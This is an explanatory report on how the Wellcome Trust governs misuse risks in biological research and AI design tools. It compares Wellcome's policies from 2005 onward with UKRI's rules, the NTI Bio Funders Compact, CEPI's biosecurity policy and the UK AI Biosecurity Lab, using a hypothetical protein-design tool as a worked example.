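In September 2023, Wellcome also joined other UK research funders in a statement on using generative AI, which produces text or images on request, to write and review funding applications. Applicants can use these tools but should acknowledge it. Reviewers must not enter confidential applications into them or use them to write their assessments. The rule for applicants depends largely on honesty, since AI-assisted writing is hard to detect reliably. The stricter rule for reviewers is easier to justify, because an application may contain years of someone else's unpublished ideas.

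## What does Wellcome do about biological research and AI tools that could be misused?

Wellcome has had rules on the misuse of biological research since 2005, long before it had any on AI. It funds work on dangerous microbes, so it can't easily avoid the problem. In evidence to Parliament in 2008, Wellcome said that its Sanger Institute had sequenced the organisms that cause plague, typhoid and tuberculosis, and that the trust had funded a national collection of disease-causing viruses since 1999. Such work is dual-use research, which is meant to do good but produces results or tools that someone could also use to do harm.

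Biosafety measures prevent accidents, such as a virus escaping from a laboratory, while biosecurity measures prevent theft, unauthorised access and deliberate misuse. A locked freezer can help with both, but it can't stop people from misusing knowledge that researchers have already published.

### The first rules, in 2005

In September 2005 Wellcome issued a joint statement with two government funders, the Medical Research Council (MRC) and the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (BBSRC). They agreed to four changes:

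- Application forms would ask about the risk that someone could misuse the research.
- Guidance for the outside experts who review applications would mention misuse.
- Funding committees would get instructions for handling any concerns.
- Guidelines on good research practice would refer to misuse.

Carr (2006), in *Managing risks of research misuse associated with grant funding activities*, lists new UK laws, growing attention from Parliament and a report by the US National Academies among the influences on the funders. The funders also consulted 32 members of their own committees. Another motive was to avoid stricter controls. According to Times Higher Education's *Research to be terror checked* (2005), Colin Blakemore, who ran the MRC, wanted scientists to regulate themselves before the government did it for them.

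The same article described three funding decisions. One team wanted to sequence the plague bacterium and put the result online, and another wanted to study the toxin that causes botulism. A third proposed using nerve toxins as the basis for new treatments. The scientific panel liked this idea but had concerns, so the proposal went to Wellcome's ethics advisers and then to its Board of Governors, which approved it. Wellcome therefore had a way to refer hard cases to more senior decision-makers, but it funded all three teams, so the examples give little idea of what it would have refused.

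### Evidence to Parliament in 2008

Wellcome saw only a limited role for itself after awarding a grant. In 2007 it and the research councils told the European Commission that funders should require institutions to follow national safety and security rules, and should penalise proven breaches, but that institutions and their regulators should check compliance during a project.

They also rejected a proposal to publish sensitive studies in two versions, with the dangerous details only in a restricted one. They doubted that anyone could define "sensitive" research, decide who should see it, or control what those people passed on. This was a good argument about scientific papers, but it is weaker for AI tools, because a developer can let people use a model through a website without giving them a copy, and can block some requests.

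Wellcome attached this response to the evidence it gave MPs in January 2008 for an inquiry into biosecurity in UK laboratories. Wellcome called the existing regulations "highly rigorous" and wanted the government to fix any gaps by improving those regulations, not by adding new ones. Because six departments and agencies shared the regulatory work, it proposed a single point of contact for each institution. It also asked for common training for biological safety officers, who oversee work with dangerous organisms, and for long-term government funding to maintain secure laboratories.

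These requests were sensible, because a safety officer who spends less time dealing with six agencies has more time for the laboratory. But the evidence gave the joint views of Wellcome and the Sanger Institute. The institute had to follow the regulations itself, so their high opinion of the regulations was not neutral.

### The 2015 statement

BBSRC, MRC and the Wellcome Trust updated their rules in July 2015. *Managing risks of research misuse* kept the four earlier measures and added a fifth, which required researchers to tell their funder and other authorities if a project's risks changed or new ones appeared.

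The funders were mainly concerned about the small share of research that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, farming, the environment or national security. Examples included work that could make a vaccine ineffective or help a disease spread. The funders also mentioned tools with many uses, and harmless projects that could become dangerous when combined with advances in another field. They didn't mention AI, but both descriptions fit it well.

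BBSRC, MRC and Wellcome Trust's *Position statement on dual use research of concern and research misuse* says institutions should keep assessing the risks of misuse as research goes on. When a team applies for a grant, it has no results yet, so it may be extremely difficult to tell whether anyone could misuse them or how serious the danger would be. Because these judgements often need scientific expertise, the funders wanted scientists to govern themselves, while listening to governments, the security services and the public.

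The funders applied the same principle to publication. Researchers everywhere need to see results to check and build on them, so any limits should be voluntary "for the foreseeable future". The funders would refuse an application if it carried a serious risk that the researchers and their institution could not manage, but they expected this to be extremely rare.

Self-governance is harder to rely on because application forms miss many risks. If most problems appear later, researchers will usually notice them first, and they may lose time, a publication or the whole project by reporting them. The funders said that institutions should protect staff who raise concerns. They gave no figures for how many applications had raised concerns since 2005, so it is hard to tell whether refusals were rare because the research was safe or because reviewers seldom looked closely.

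### Wellcome's current policy

Wellcome now has its own rules, set out in its *Biosafety, biosecurity and research misuse policy*. The policy is undated, but Wellcome's *Responsible conduct of research* page already referred to it on 27 July 2026. The guidelines on that page are marked as updated on 30 September 2025, which may be when the new policy appeared or may relate to an earlier change. On 28 July 2026 the policy list in Wellcome's *Grant conditions* still included the joint statement, so for a time applicants could have found both.

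The policy covers all research that Wellcome funds and mentions AI, gene synthesis, changes to pathogens, and "mirror life". Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, but life uses only one of them. A mirror organism would be built from the opposite forms, and some scientists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise it. Wellcome doesn't ban this work, and researchers who want to make a mirror organism have the same general duties as those modifying an ordinary microbe. That seems too lenient if those fears are justified.

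Institutions must follow local law, or international standards where there is none, and meet at least the standards in nine international agreements and guides. These include the Biological Weapons Convention and several sets of guidance from the World Health Organization. They must also:

- provide suitable containment facilities and have them inspected regularly
- make a person or committee responsible for biological risks throughout each project
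- train anyone who handles biological agents, including visitors
- protect biological data and computer systems
- have a way to report accidents, near misses and new risks
- show that they have considered how to use AI biological design tools responsibly, where these pose a risk.

An AI biological design tool is a system trained on biological data that predicts or proposes molecules, such as proteins or DNA sequences.

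Researchers must describe the risks in their application and consider safer methods, such as a computer simulation or a weakened organism. They must justify any choice to use a more dangerous method. They must assess the risks before starting, get independent expert advice, and keep checking the risks as the work proceeds. They must also tell Wellcome about any significant change in risk, any accident or near miss that affects safety or security, and any organism that is unexpectedly dangerous.

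Wellcome will pay for training, for travel to it, and for some of the time of staff who manage biological risks, if the institution doesn't already provide them. This is one of the best parts of the policy because, without it, a well-run but poor laboratory could lose out to a rich university that already has a safety department. That could hinder Wellcome's aim of funding more research in Africa and Asia.

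Wellcome's approach to enforcement has also changed since 2007. Wellcome says that its audits may check whether institutions are following its funding policies, and that it may impose sanctions if they aren't. This is more than Wellcome once thought a funder should do, though it falls short of regular inspections.

### The research councils' version

The MRC and BBSRC, both part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), rewrote the 2015 statement without Wellcome. UKRI's *How BBSRC and MRC manage risks of research misuse* explains that engineering biology, AI and the threats had all changed, but not why Wellcome was no longer involved. UKRI has since extended the new rules to everything it funds. The latest version, *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, dates from 2 June 2026.

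UKRI's rules for researchers are similar to Wellcome's. Both cover AI and mirror life, and both require researchers to consider safer methods and report new risks. UKRI also wants the expected benefits to "significantly outweigh" the risks. For work abroad, UKRI requires researchers to meet both UK and local standards and follow the stricter one where they differ, while Wellcome takes local circumstances into account.

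UKRI is much more open about its own role in the process. It asks reviewers whether a risky project is justified and whether the applicants have properly considered alternatives. If someone raises a concern, UKRI may consult more experts, require a formal risk assessment before work starts, or make funding conditional on a safety committee's review. It can also set conditions that let it monitor risks during the project. Applicants may worry that they will lose the grant if they admit to a risk, so UKRI promises that doing so won't count against them.

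Wellcome's current policy doesn't specify who at Wellcome reads the applicant's account of the risks, when that person should consult a specialist, or what would lead to a refusal. Wellcome may have internal procedures for this. But in its 2015 statement, Wellcome told applicants that reviewers and funding committees would consider misuse, and the current policy leaves this out.

### An example: a protein-design tool

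Suppose a university team wants a grant to build an AI tool that designs proteins for new medicines. The researchers plan to train a model on known proteins, make a few of its most promising designs in the laboratory, and put the model online for anyone to download. They have no interest in designing toxins, but they don't know whether the finished model could help someone else do so.

Under the 2015 rules, the team would have answered a question about misuse in the short and medium term, and could truthfully have written that its own experiments were harmless. An alert reviewer might have noticed that the tool had many other uses and asked for a plan to manage them. If the model later turned out to be more dangerous than expected, the team would have had to report it. The rules would have left publication mostly to the researchers' judgement.

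The current policy makes the problem harder to overlook. The team would have to describe the risks in its application, assess them before starting, and get independent advice. It would also have to consider safer approaches, such as leaving some data out of the training set or testing the model before releasing it. The university would have to show that it had thought about the responsible use of such tools, and Wellcome could help pay for the extra expertise.

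However, much of the policy still seems to be written for laboratories. A university safety committee may know a lot about ventilation and protective clothing but have no one who can test an AI model. Wellcome requires researchers to report an unexpectedly dangerous organism, but has no equivalent rule for a model with an unexpectedly dangerous ability. The team would have to treat the ability as a "significant" change in risk, and the policy doesn't define how large a change must be to count as significant.

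The policy's biggest gap is that it doesn't say when a team may publish a model, who should decide, or what tests should come first, although it does apply to the dual-use implications of data, technologies and publications. Wellcome also wants researchers to make their results freely available whenever possible. Two teams with the same results could release the model differently and both believe they were following the rules. A cautious team might let approved users run it on the team's own servers, while another might let anyone download it and be unable to recall the copies if that proved a mistake.

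UKRI goes a little further. It lists unrestricted access to some predictive tools as a possible misuse risk, and researchers must consider national security before they share their work. But it doesn't set a test for releasing a model either.

### The Bio Funders Compact

In June 2024 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US security charity, launched a set of public commitments for organisations that fund biological research. It did so with the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a funder of vaccine development that Wellcome helped to found. NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact* lists CEPI, the Global Health Security Fund and Sentinel Bio as the three signatories. Like most other large funders, Wellcome is not on the list.

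The table compares the five commitments with Wellcome's published rules.

| Commitment | Wellcome's published rules |
|---|---|
| Review biosafety and biosecurity before funding | Applicants must describe the risks, but the current policy doesn't explain how Wellcome reviews them |
| Assess researchers' safety and security practices after funding | Researchers must report problems, and Wellcome may audit institutions |
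| Make a plan for carrying out the commitments | The policy doesn't include one |
| Put a person or team in charge of reviews | Institutions must do this, but the policy names no one at Wellcome |
| Share good practice with other funders | Wellcome wrote joint rules with the research councils in 2005 and 2015, but the current policy makes no such promise |

Wellcome comes closest to NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024) on assessment after funding. It falls well short of the first commitment, at least on paper. The compact says qualified staff should compare a project with safer ways of answering the same question, and with not doing the research at all. They should also check the team's training and laboratories. Wellcome's policy leaves most of this to the applicants and their institutions, who have an interest in the project being funded.

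Much of what Wellcome funds has no serious potential for misuse, so a full review of every grant would waste a lot of time. A quick first check could identify the few proposals that need a specialist. NTI published guidance for this purpose in 2025, which Wellcome could use without signing anything.

Funders also discuss these problems at meetings that NTI and CEPI organise. Wellcome isn't among the eight organisations that NTI names as attending the first, in October 2024. At the second, in May 2025, funders discussed AI design tools and agreed that responsible use and fair access both mattered, according to NTI's *Biological Research Funders Prioritize Stronger Biosecurity and Biosafety Practices*. NTI didn't publish an attendance list for that meeting, so Wellcome may have taken part.

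### CEPI and the AI Biosecurity Lab

CEPI has since turned its commitments into rules. *Strengthening biosecurity and biosafety oversight*, by Shallcross and Hebbeler, describes CEPI's first biosecurity policy, which it began to introduce in 2026. The policy covers nine areas, including emergency plans, secure data and the responsible use of new technologies. Researchers must assess whether their work could create a virus more likely to cause an epidemic, and take care when buying synthetic DNA and the machines that make it. The rules apply first to new awards.

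CEPI wants to develop vaccines much faster, which means supporting work on dangerous viruses in many countries with different laws. A common set of rules is therefore useful, and CEPI has promised to help researchers follow it. Wellcome helped create CEPI, but Shallcross and Hebbeler, who work on biosecurity at CEPI, don't mention Wellcome having any role in writing the rules. The rules don't bind researchers funded only by Wellcome.

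Wellcome could also influence the field by funding research on how to govern AI in biology. Its rules don't show whether it has done so, and finding out would require checking its grant records.

The UK government has become more worried about these risks since Wellcome praised its regulations in 2008. Its *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) implementation report warns that AI and engineering biology are developing faster than policy, leaving gaps in oversight. On 24 October 2026 the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will use AI to defend against biological threats. The lab has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly as computing, credits and access to their models. Google DeepMind and the British company Basecamp Research are also partners.

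The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) doesn't mention Wellcome, and no other sign that Wellcome is involved in the lab has been found. Wellcome could still join, since the government wants charitable funding for the lab and plans to include people from charities on its scientific advisory committee. But the lab will start with detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster, so even then the team with the protein-design tool would need Wellcome to tell it whether it could put its model online.
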